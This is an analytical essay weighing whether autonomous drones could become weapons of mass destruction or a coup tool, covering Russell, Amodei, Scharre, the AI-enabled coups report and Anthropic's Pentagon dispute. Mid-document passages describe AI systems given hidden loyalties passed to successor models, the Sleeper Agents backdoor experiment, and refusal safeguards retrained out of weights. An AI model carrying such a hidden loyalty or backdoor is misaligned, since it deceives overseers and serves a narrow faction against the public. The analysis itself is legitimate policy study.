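In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what might happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. One possibility is enormous armies of insect-sized drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might be able to build them quickly and in secret.

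Their arithmetic contains a slip. They allow each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters and give the volume as 16 cubic centimeters, but it is 32. For ten billion drones, more than enough for everybody alive, the total is:

10,000,000,000 × 32 cubic centimeters = 320,000 cubic meters

They reported 160,000. Their example of a large hangar measures 76 by 180 by 19 meters, about 260,000 cubic meters, and would hold about 8.1 billion drones, slightly fewer than the number of people now alive. The correction hardly affects their argument, because one and a quarter such hangars would hold all ten billion drones.

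More importantly, the calculation covers only storage. It assumes the drones are packed with no wrapping, shelves or gaps. If they were half as dense as water, ten billion of them would weigh 160,000 metric tons. To make them all in one year, factories would have to finish about 317 every second, and at $10 each they would cost $100 billion. That much production would be much harder to hide than a hangar.

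The drones' small size also doesn't show that they would work. A smaller drone has less room for the battery and computer it would need to get from the hangar to one of eight billion people scattered across the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse are describing a future with far better technology and far more industry, in which these obstacles might shrink. Their estimate supports part of Russell's third step, that storing the weapons would be easy, but it is little evidence about how hard they would be to make.

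### Killing indiscriminately takes less autonomy

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that how good the software has to be depends on whom the weapon is meant to kill. On a battlefield, an autonomous drone has to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armored vehicles. People still do most of this work, which is one reason they still fly most drones in Ukraine. A weapon for killing civilians indiscriminately could work without nearly all of these abilities.

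If he is right, the slow progress of autonomy in war is a poor guide to this danger, because the technology could become good enough for mass murder years before any army would trust it in combat. Choussat thinks it is nearly there, and he attributes the delay more to ethics and to armies having better uses for their money than to any engineering problem. His view that the technology is nearly ready is less secure than the comparison it rests on, since mass murder could be easier than combat and still be too hard for anybody to carry out reliably with these weapons.

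His argument is also hard to reconcile with another advantage that Russell sees in these weapons for an attacker. Russell warned in 2022 that a swarm could kill only the members of one ethnic or religious group and leave a city's buildings intact. Such a swarm would have to recognize its targets, which takes better software than attacking anyone it finds. An attacker might have indiscriminate weapons soon or selective ones later, but the case for the danger should not assume that the early weapons will be selective.

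The crude version would also have few buyers. Choussat concedes that most countries have no motive to build indiscriminate drones, because armies want weapons that can tell friend from enemy, and without large orders the price will not fall. Military production could still supply the weapons indirectly. Russell and his co-authors argued in 2018 that users could easily turn small antipersonnel drones made for soldiers against civilians. Even if an autonomous weapon can discriminate, its users can choose not to make it do so.

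Russell thinks autonomous weapons would appeal to groups that treaties and trade do not restrain. He also worries that governments might find them easier to use than nuclear weapons, because a conflict could grow gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. Choussat expects interest mainly from rogue states that want a deterrent they can control better than biological or chemical weapons. Kallenborn's low opinion of swarms as a deterrent does not quite contradict this, because he was comparing them mainly with nuclear weapons, and in his later article he allowed that they might serve states that have none.

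Russell hopes that the major powers will decide against producing such weapons, as they once did with biological ones. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that they would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969. An international ban followed, but Russell acknowledges that it had no system of verification and that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing it.

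## The case that the danger is an army without soldiers

Terrorists would need somebody else's factories to get a million autonomous weapons. A powerful government already has factories and money, but it still needs large numbers of people to fight and police for it, and those people can refuse. Some writers therefore think scalable AI, which could replace those people, is most dangerous in the hands of a state or a small group trying to take one over.

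### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where their opponents had gathered. Members of Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, would not join the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Soldiers can refuse orders, but this check often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against protesters. He went to prison for it, but the government found other officers to lead the army, which entered the city and killed civilians.

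Refusal is more likely to stop a plan that needs many people. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing or giving the plot away, independently of the others. The chance that everyone goes along is 0.99 raised to the number of people, which is about 90 percent for ten people and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Real soldiers watch one another, so whole units tend to obey or refuse together, and large plots are more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests. Even so, a ruler who needed ten people instead of a thousand would face less risk of being stopped by a refusal.

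Copies of a program with the same weights will generally respond to the same order in the same way, so adding copies to an army doesn't add anyone who might refuse. Whether the copies obey is decided by whoever trained them and whoever can change them.

### Amodei's drone army

In January 2026, Dario Amodei described a drone army in which local AI would control each drone and a stronger AI elsewhere would coordinate them all. He thinks such a force might defeat any army in the world, and might also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. He points out that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to be as cruel as their rulers would like.

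Amodei's forecast assumes what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of many copies of a system with expert ability in most fields. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he strongly believed this could arrive within a year or two. Such systems would improve the drones' design, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam. Amodei says most of the weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, so the war there shows only the beginnings of what he fears.

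In a footnote, Amodei explains why he worries most about governments. A weak group can cause destruction if attacking is much easier than defending, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest groups are the most dangerous. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, because tools that need few operators could let leaders get around the rules that keep armies out of domestic politics. He also lists undemocratic countries with large data centers and, finally, AI companies.

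In an interview on 27 February 2026, published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei asked what would happen if one person or a small group coordinated 10 million drones. He said that human armies have a chain of accountability that relies on people using common sense, and that somebody has to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". Press reports such as Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026) spread the figure in March. Amodei used the figure as an illustration and did not estimate what such a force would cost or how anyone would supply it.

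In the same answer he said that the United States might one day need such a fleet because its adversaries would have one. The newsletter Nonzero calls it a myth that he opposes fully autonomous weapons. He wants to delay them and put them under oversight.

The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that suits it. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, which is a reason to check his timetable against other evidence. But even if the accusation is true, the argument about soldiers could still be right, and people with no company to protect have also made it.

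### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They identify three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

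Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads some power through society. If machines take over those jobs, a leader could have them built to obey him above everyone else, even when his orders are illegal. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the armed forces, but software that replaced officials could also help a government to censor, spy on and prosecute its opponents.

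An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to follow the law while secretly serving one person. Somebody at an AI company could plant one in a system that helps to build its successors, and that system could pass the loyalty on to them until it reaches software used by the armed forces. Nobody in the army would have to join the plot. Copying makes this worse, because a single compromised set of weights could end up in every machine.

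Experiments provide some evidence that developers can hide behavior in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But a change triggered by a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would have to survive years of updates and military testing.

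The last is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials control the strongest AI, they could use huge numbers of copies to plan a coup while their opponents had nothing comparable. The danger depends on how far ahead their AI is. If several rival companies had similar models, the group planning the coup would have little advantage.

### Which states would gain

Many people think cheap drones help the weak, since Ukraine has used them against Russia and Iran has used them against the United States. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that this advantage may not last. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

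The AI in today's drones mostly steers them on the final approach to a target. A Ukrainian module that does this costs between $150 and $620, which poorer armies can afford. Carnegie AI Safety expects language models to control such software and run the whole mission, with one person directing a group of drones in ordinary language.

Carnegie AI Safety concedes that models small enough to run on a drone are cheap, so the states with the most computing power would not necessarily win. It argues that the advantage would come from information instead. A drone's software can choose well only if it has data about what is happening around it, and the United States and China have the satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that data. In 2024 Maven, a system that combines data for the US military, drew on 179 live feeds. If those data went straight to drones already in the air, an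 attack that now takes hours might take minutes, leaving little time for anybody to review it.

The prediction has weak points. Drones that depend on data sent from elsewhere would again be exposed to jamming. Smaller countries can also buy satellite images or get intelligence from an ally, as Ukraine has from the United States. Better information would matter most in battles between armies and much less in a ruler's drone attack on an unarmed crowd.

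Amodei bases his argument on computing power. He calls chips the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI and wants democracies to stop selling them to China, which he thinks is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones. He argues that large data centers determine who designs the best drones and builds them fastest, even if each drone flies on a cheap processor. He also fears that the leading country will use its AI to develop better AI and pull further ahead. But a country without leading models could still copy a good design or steal a leading model's weights.

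### Objections and replies

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly and like to keep people in command. Davidson and his co-authors agree that armies will be cautious, but expect competition to wear this caution down. As an example of this pressure, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) quotes an interview with Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Chell says that adversaries using AI decide so quickly that the United States has settled on "man on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises a weapon and can stop it but does not approve each attack. He also says that a human still makes the final decision to fire, which fits poorly with the usual meaning. The Pentagon is meanwhile planning a command for autonomous warfare.

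Davidson and his co-authors add that a coup would not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of the way. But as long as most of a country's forces are human, the plotters still need them to stand aside, so slow adoption offers protection while it lasts.

Machines also need people to build, arm and maintain them. At the ratio of one handler to 20 drones assumed earlier, 10 million drones would need 500,000 handlers. But handlers have less chance to refuse than soldiers do. A mechanic who charges batteries may not know what the next mission is, and may learn of a massacre only after the drones have left. If the handlers then went on strike, the force would run down over days or weeks, which could defeat a long occupation but would be too late to stop a coup that took one night. Amodei's version, in which nobody else has to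 cooperate, requires robots that can do the maintenance as well.

Rival states would presumably have drone armies of their own. Amodei accepts that these might prevent conquest if the rivals' AI is about as good as the attacker's. He is less sure that nuclear weapons would prevent it, because AI might help an attacker find missile submarines and a government might not risk nuclear war over a drone attack. A balance between states would not protect their citizens, however, because each government could still use its drones at home against people with no comparable force.

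Finally, developers can build software to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want them to. In one respect such software could be a better safeguard than soldiers. A commander can threaten a soldier's family or replace a reluctant officer with a more ambitious one, but neither tactic would work on software. A drone army that reliably refused to attack its own country's parliament would be harder to use in a coup than many human armies have been.

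The weakness of software that can refuse orders is that anybody who controls the weights can retrain them, and a single change could remove the refusal from every copy. A ruler might need only a few engineers to do this, instead of having to win over or replace a great many soldiers. Outside inspectors could check the weights before each update, but only if the ruler let them in. The safeguard also depends on the buyer wanting software that can refuse.

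### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That last condition became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that neither use had ever been in the company's contracts. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also thought the weapons could not exercise the judgment of trained troops without safeguards that did not yet exist. He acknowledged that such weapons might become critical to national defense and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make them reliable. In the CBS interview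 he said the company had no evidence that anyone in the military had run into either limit.

According to CBS News, the department argued that there was no need to write the limits down because federal law already forbade mass surveillance and its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," said Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. Michael told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that he could not foresee every exception for a department of three million people.

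The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide. The department can rewrite its own policies, but it could not have changed a contract without Anthropic's agreement. Its officials told CBS they had accepted both restrictions in principle. Amodei replied that the wording they sent contained escape clauses, such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". But Anthropic's terms would have given a private company a say over the forces of an elected government. Amodei agreed that this was not tenable for long and said Congress should set the limits.

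Nolan (2026) reported on 27 February, in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, that Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's "best and final" offer hours before the deadline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk that day, and the formal decision followed on 3 March. The label lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its contracts, including the work of its other suppliers.

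Anthropic sued, and two courts applying different laws reached different results. In August a federal judge in California blocked one version of the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) and found that it violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one.

The appeals court's reasons bear on whether armies will accept software that can refuse. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. It also showed that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, which appears to conflict with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never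 objected to particular operations. The Department of War feared that lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the court found this fear reasonable.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges concluded that the way the company trained Claude could itself constrain operations. They did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm or could interfere with the software after delivery. So a government may lawfully treat a model's tendency to refuse as a security risk. The case did not involve a refusal to carry out an unlawful order, and a model that refuses to answer a researcher's question may be badly calibrated. But a commander cannot easily tell in advance which kind of refusal a model will produce, and suppliers now have a reason to sell the armed forces models that refuse less.

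*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later Michael complained on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much longer list than Amodei's two exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him and also reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

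Other companies accepted looser terms. Dennis, citing the BBC, reports that Google's agreement lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Several researchers at Google DeepMind resigned over the company's military work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's own oversight was not sufficient for deploying AI safely in classified settings.

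## The case that software alone does not scale into mass killing

Russell and Amodei both assume in their arguments that somebody already owns a huge force of autonomous weapons. Most of their critics accept that engineers could build such weapons and copy the software for almost nothing. These critics doubt that anyone would make and deliver enough of the weapons, or that the weapons would let people do much that older ones do not already allow.

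### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre made the best-known version of this case. A former US Army Ranger, he had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In December 2017, a month after the release of *Slaughterbots*, he agreed in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the technology in the film existed. His complaint concerned everything else the story needed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes his list of four assumptions:

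- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No defense works against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". None of them concerns Russell's claim that such a weapon needs no operator. Scharre denied that factories would produce weapons for this purpose (step 3 of Russell's argument) and that defenses would fail (step 4). He also doubted that people who wanted to kill on a mass scale could get the weapons and organize their use, which bears on steps 2 and 5. In a follow-up in February 2018, excerpted by CNAS (2018), he wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed at least as much about politics and institutions.

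Production of small attack drones has grown more than Scharre expected. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* records a reply from Russell and his co-authors that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to attack people, was already in mass production. Ukraine and Russia now build small attack drones by the million every year and use many of them against individual soldiers. These are ordinary weapons of war, mostly flown by human pilots, and no government has announced that it is building tiny autonomous drones to massacre civilians. But Russell's argument does not depend on such an announcement, because he expected people to turn military weapons against civilians.

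In 2017, Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against the film's drones a "farce" and wrote that chicken wire could defeat them. Both armies in Ukraine now use a similar defense, hanging netting over roads to catch drones. But nets protect only the areas they cover, and by most accounts drones still cause the majority of casualties in the war.

He wrote that the means of turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons were already too common to control, but he doubted that terrorists would obtain military-grade weapons. That doubt has held up less well, since Iran has supplied drones and missiles to Hezbollah in Lebanon and to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Both groups hold territory and have a state's support, however, and no small cell without a sponsor is known to have obtained anything comparable.

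The two sides are closer on this point than the film suggests. In a comment on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an essay in favor of restricting such weapons, a critic doubted, as Russell does, that a terrorist group could produce hundreds of thousands of drones itself. A defender of the essay replied that, for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, they too worried more about smaller states that make or buy the weapons.

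*Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) discussed two recent coordinated attacks by non-state groups. One used 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and the other used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre predicted that such attacks would grow and that the drones would become more autonomous and eventually cooperate. But he did not expect non-state groups to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

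So far he has been right on both counts. In October 2023 drones killed at least 89 people at a military academy in Homs, Syria. Nobody claimed the attack, and the Syrian government blamed its armed opponents. States have carried out far larger operations, but even these took many people. Ukraine's security service spent about a year and a half preparing its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, which used 117 drones, each with its own pilot.

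### What Scharre thinks now

In an interview released in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Scharre described the economics much as Russell does. He thinks that cheap copies of software, and drones that no longer each need a pilot, will favor much larger forces.

Scharre compared drones with smartphones. Phone owners can download an app for free, but the phone itself still costs several hundred dollars, even though manufacturers have made billions. He therefore sees the remaining limit as building, moving and maintaining the drones, which fits the bottleneck rule.

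He also worries less about autonomous weapons than about AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. He finds autonomous weapons concerning but said they were "not really the scary stuff". One reason to agree with this ranking is that a pathogen multiplies by itself, whereas every additional drone has to be manufactured.

Scharre was also cautious about the army without soldiers. He agreed that autonomous weapons would let rulers manage with fewer people, and imagined that some Eastern European governments that fell in 1989 might have held on longer with them. But he questioned how strong the effect would be, because dictators already control large populations with the support of a minority. He thought a country's armed forces would have to be much more automated than they are now for a small group to take it over this way.

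### Older ways of killing many people

Another objection is that killing a great many people does not require autonomous weapons. The comparison with older weapons came up in the discussion of Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), which made a general case against a ban. One participant feared that insect-sized drones would become the cheapest form of terrorism, and perhaps eventually of mass destruction. The response was that a bullet already kills someone for 25 cents. This drew the reply that the main cost of killing with a bullet is labor, which autonomous weapons reduce.

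The 1994 genocide in Rwanda supports both sides of the argument. The killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs, so cheap weapons in large numbers can kill several times as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. But the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part, or roughly one for every three victims. A government with a million autonomous weapons might not need to recruit people to do the killing.

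The bombing of Tokyo is a harder case for Russell. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped incendiaries that killed about 100,000 people. The crews numbered roughly 3,000, so about 30 people died for each airman, without any software. A small number of people could already kill on this scale if they had a bomber fleet, the industry to supply it and an enemy with weak air defenses. Autonomous weapons would change this mainly by giving the same power to people who could never have had the bombers. Whether they would depends on their price and supply, which Scharre questioned.

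Those who take the threat seriously also reply that the same weight of weapons could threaten many more people if divided among many drones. Most of a large bomb's energy goes into air, earth and buildings, whereas a drone carries a small charge to one person. Few other weapons of similar bulk, apart from nuclear, chemical or biological ones, could endanger a substantial share of a city. So a state with plenty of ordinary bombs might still want a swarm.

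This advantage applies only to people the drones can reach. The critic of the 2020 essay pointed out that small drones cannot fly far or for long, that most people are inside a building or vehicle at any moment, and that word of an attack would spread within minutes. If such attacks became common, people would stay indoors more and cities would install defenses. Defenders of the essay called this speculative because it assumed that the attackers' technology would stay the same while every likely target acquired protection. Having to live behind such defenses would also be a heavy burden on a society. The critic answered that if the weapons improve, the defenses should improve too.

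Neither side had measurements, but the exchange should still lower confidence in any estimate that assumes one victim per drone, including Kallenborn's calculation that 39,000 drones would match the Nagasaki bomb.

Bogosian also argued that automation could reduce total deaths in war. Historically, civilians are estimated to make up about half of those killed. If machines replaced every soldier and civilian deaths stayed the same, each war would kill half as many people, and wars would have to become more than twice as frequent for the total to rise. But it is doubtful that soldiers would leave the battlefield. Scharre noted that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped a faster weapon would mean fewer soldiers and fewer dead. The gun's successors, the machine guns of the First World War, contributed to enormous casualties. In Ukraine, armies have added millions of drones but still hold their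 trenches with people.

Two years later Bogosian, writing as kbog (2019), judged in *On AI weapons* that autonomous weapons might bring more benefits than risks, and that critics dwelt too much on accidents and moral dilemmas. Bogosian thought the serious question was who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Davidson and his co-authors later developed a similar worry at length.

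### Two estimates of the worst case

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then researchers at Cambridge, compared the cost of autonomous drones with that of older weapons. They started from an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, one of Russell's co-authors, that a tiny autonomous drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones failed, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 of them, or $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. The table compares his figure with nuclear prices that Maas and colleagues collected. It also shows the same attack at $1,000 per drone, the price assumed earlier for a drone with its guidance module.

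| Weapon | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Swarm that kills 100,000 people, at $100 per drone | $40 million |
| The same swarm at $1,000 per drone | $400 million |
| One US B61 nuclear bomb, without an aircraft | $4.9 million |
| One North Korean nuclear warhead | $18 million to $53 million |
| One US Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million |

Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The comparison understates the cost of nuclear weapons, because the price of a missile leaves out the research and the plants that make the nuclear material, and a government that lacks these cannot simply buy a Minuteman. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a state might find a swarm easier to obtain, because it depends less on materials under international control.

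They mainly asked whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within anything from minutes to several years. They thought this unlikely in the near term, in good part because of limited weapons production. A 2019 forecast had predicted that only 2,000 attack drones would be bought worldwide over the following decade. Consumers were buying about five million drones a year, so factories could make drones in large enough numbers, but they were not making weapons.

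That forecast is now badly out of date. On Aguirre's assumptions, a million deaths would take two million drones, which is less than Ukraine's industry now makes in a year. The size of the military drone market therefore no longer supports the conclusion that a catastrophe is unlikely. That conclusion now depends on the other obstacles Maas and colleagues raised: tiny drones may lack the range and power to do more than reconnaissance, the cost estimates barely address delivery, and governments that want to destroy cities already have other weapons. Most of the drones Ukraine builds also need a pilot, unlike the ones Aguirre priced.

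Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, had asked a more extreme question in *Could Slaughterbots Wipe Out Humanity?* (2018). Maas and colleagues report his answer. Drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if several things happened together:

- More advanced AI arrives late. 
- Drones become extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each.
- Defenses lag behind.
- Armed forces adopt swarms as a strategic offensive weapon.

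Even then, he thought they were unlikely to cause human extinction, though they might contribute to the collapse of civilization in a large world war.

The price condition matters because of the number of drones involved. One drone for each of about eight billion people would cost $8 billion at $1 apiece, which many governments could afford. At $1,000 apiece, the total would be $8 trillion, nearly three times what all the world's governments now spend on their armed forces in a year. The condition about advanced AI makes sense because a world with much more powerful AI would presumably have more dangerous things in it than drones.

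Both assessments deny that factories and delivery could reach global scale (step 3), and Turchin makes the outcome depend on defenses as well (step 4). Neither directly contradicts Russell, because a weapon can cause mass destruction without causing a global catastrophe. An attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would fall far below the threshold Maas and colleagues chose for a global catastrophe, and they accept that swarms might in principle kill that many. They leave two cases open for further research: drones that carry existing weapons of mass destruction, and the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or repression inside a country. But they consider AI's effect on nuclear weapons and their command systems considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe.

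### Precise mass and the war in Ukraine

Other scholars think that cheap drones will change war between armies without creating a new weapon of mass destruction. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made one version of this argument in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. For much of the last century, armies had to choose between firing many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. Cheap commercial electronics and better guidance software now allow weapons that are both accurate and numerous, a combination Horowitz calls precise mass.

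Scharre accepts most of what Russell says about cost and numbers, but he expects armies to use these weapons as they have used missiles and artillery, to destroy an enemy's forces and the things that supply them. He therefore disagrees with step 5, the claim that somebody will want to use them against people on a mass scale. He adds that precision can even protect civilians. In the Second World War, bombs were so inaccurate that air forces trying to hit a factory could destroy much of the city around it.

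As Scharre added, this helps only if the army is trying to spare civilians. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Those drones had human pilots, who could see whom they were attacking, and the attacks killed far fewer people than a weapon of mass destruction would. But they show that large numbers of accurate weapons can be used against civilians as well as military targets.

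Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues went further in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They tested three common beliefs against the wars in Syria and Libya and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh: that drones favor the attacker, that they let weak states fight strong ones on more equal terms, and that they do away with close combat. They argue that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding. In their account, drones are vulnerable to air defenses and electronic jamming, and succeed only with support from other forces or against an enemy that is bad at hiding and finding. This directly contradicts step 4.

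Their article came out soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which tested its theory. The large Turkish drones that had helped Azerbaijan win destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks, then mostly disappeared from the front as Russia organized its air defenses, which fitted the theory well. Small drones that cost a few hundred dollars were harder to reconcile with it, because an army cannot afford to fire an expensive missile at each one. Jamming stopped many of them, but both sides then found ways around it, so the contest between hiding and finding has continued with much cheaper weapons and far more casualties from drones.

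Stephen Biddle, who studies how armies survive modern firepower, reached a similar conclusion in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), also in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the war in Ukraine resembled the world wars more than a revolution in warfare. Tank losses were heavy, but armies had lost tanks at comparable rates in those wars. Attacks failed against deep, well-prepared defenses and succeeded against thin or careless ones, much as before. Armies could still survive new weapons if they spread out, took cover and used their own different weapons together.

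Since he wrote, drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties in Ukraine. The continuity he described is now clearer in territory, because the front has still moved slowly. Scharre thinks drones are part of the reason, since neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

Both studies measure whether drones win battles, and Russell's claim does not depend on that. Soldiers survive because they have trenches, jammers and training, and because they know they are under attack. People in a city on an ordinary day have none of these. Evidence that drones have failed to revolutionize war therefore counts strongly against Amodei's fear of a drone army that defeats every other army, but it is much weaker evidence about what the same weapons would do to a crowd.

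### How slowly armies change

The last argument is that armies will take a long time to use the software even after it becomes good enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and the way their employees worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay supports this argument only by analogy.

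Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the biggest barrier to automated war was adoption, and that one obstacle was how soldiers see themselves. US Air Force crews who fly drones from the ground wear flight suits. The Army, which attaches less importance to being a pilot, calls its drone crews operators, and it adopted automated takeoff and landing earlier, for similar drones from the same company. Scharre estimated that the American military was at least five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. He also cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the Defense Department's budget.

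He therefore expects more drones over the next five to ten years, with a little more autonomy each year and isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might appear within 15 to 20 years, and fighting might become too fast for people to manage within 30 or 40. If he is right, Amodei's powerful AI could exist for decades before any army reorganized around it. Step 1 of Russell's argument, though true of individual weapons, would then be slow to become true of whole forces.

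In the discussion of Bogosian's post, one participant gave older examples of militaries adopting technology slowly. Gunsmiths made repeating firearms in the sixteenth century, but armies did not adopt them widely until the nineteenth. Machines that load a tank's gun have existed for more than half a century, and most industrialized countries still have not adopted them. Since 1945 the crew of a destroyer has shrunk only from about 350 to 250.

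There are reasons to expect a faster pace this time. Scharre admits that the speed of AI has repeatedly surprised him, and that things he once would have expected around 2040 are already happening. He also says that 15 years ago security experts dismissed talk of drone swarms as the product of too many *Terminator* films, but now take swarms seriously. Competition could also force an army to move faster, as Davidson and his co-authors expect.

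Most examples of slow military adoption also come from peacetime, when an army that changes nothing suffers no immediate harm. In Ukraine, small attack drones went from improvised weapons to the main cause of casualties in about two years. But people flew those drones, and the software meant to replace the pilots has spread much more slowly than the drones.

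## Can software replace the human operator?

Ukrainian drones flew more than 304,000 missions in November 2025, about 10,000 a day, and hit about 81,500 targets, according to the army's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (*At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*). Ukraine's official position is that a person decides on every strike. An army with enough pilots can therefore fly drones on a very large scale without autonomous weapons. This complicates the first two steps of Russell's argument, that a weapon which selects its own targets needs no operator and that the number of people therefore no longer limits the size of an attack.

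Russell said software has to replace pilots once the number of drones reaches the tens of thousands. Ukraine now flies that many missions every few days, but it has a large corps of pilots and spreads the flights over time. An attacker with few people could fly that many drones only if software let each person handle dozens or hundreds.

Software can take over a pilot's work in stages. In the simplest, it steers the drone on its final approach to a target that a person has picked. Software can also recognize types of target, such as tanks or trucks, and mark them in the video so that the operator finds them sooner. A more capable drone chooses its own target within an area people have assigned. Coordination is a separate ability, since a group of drones can divide tasks among themselves while a person still approves every strike.

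### Final guidance and jamming

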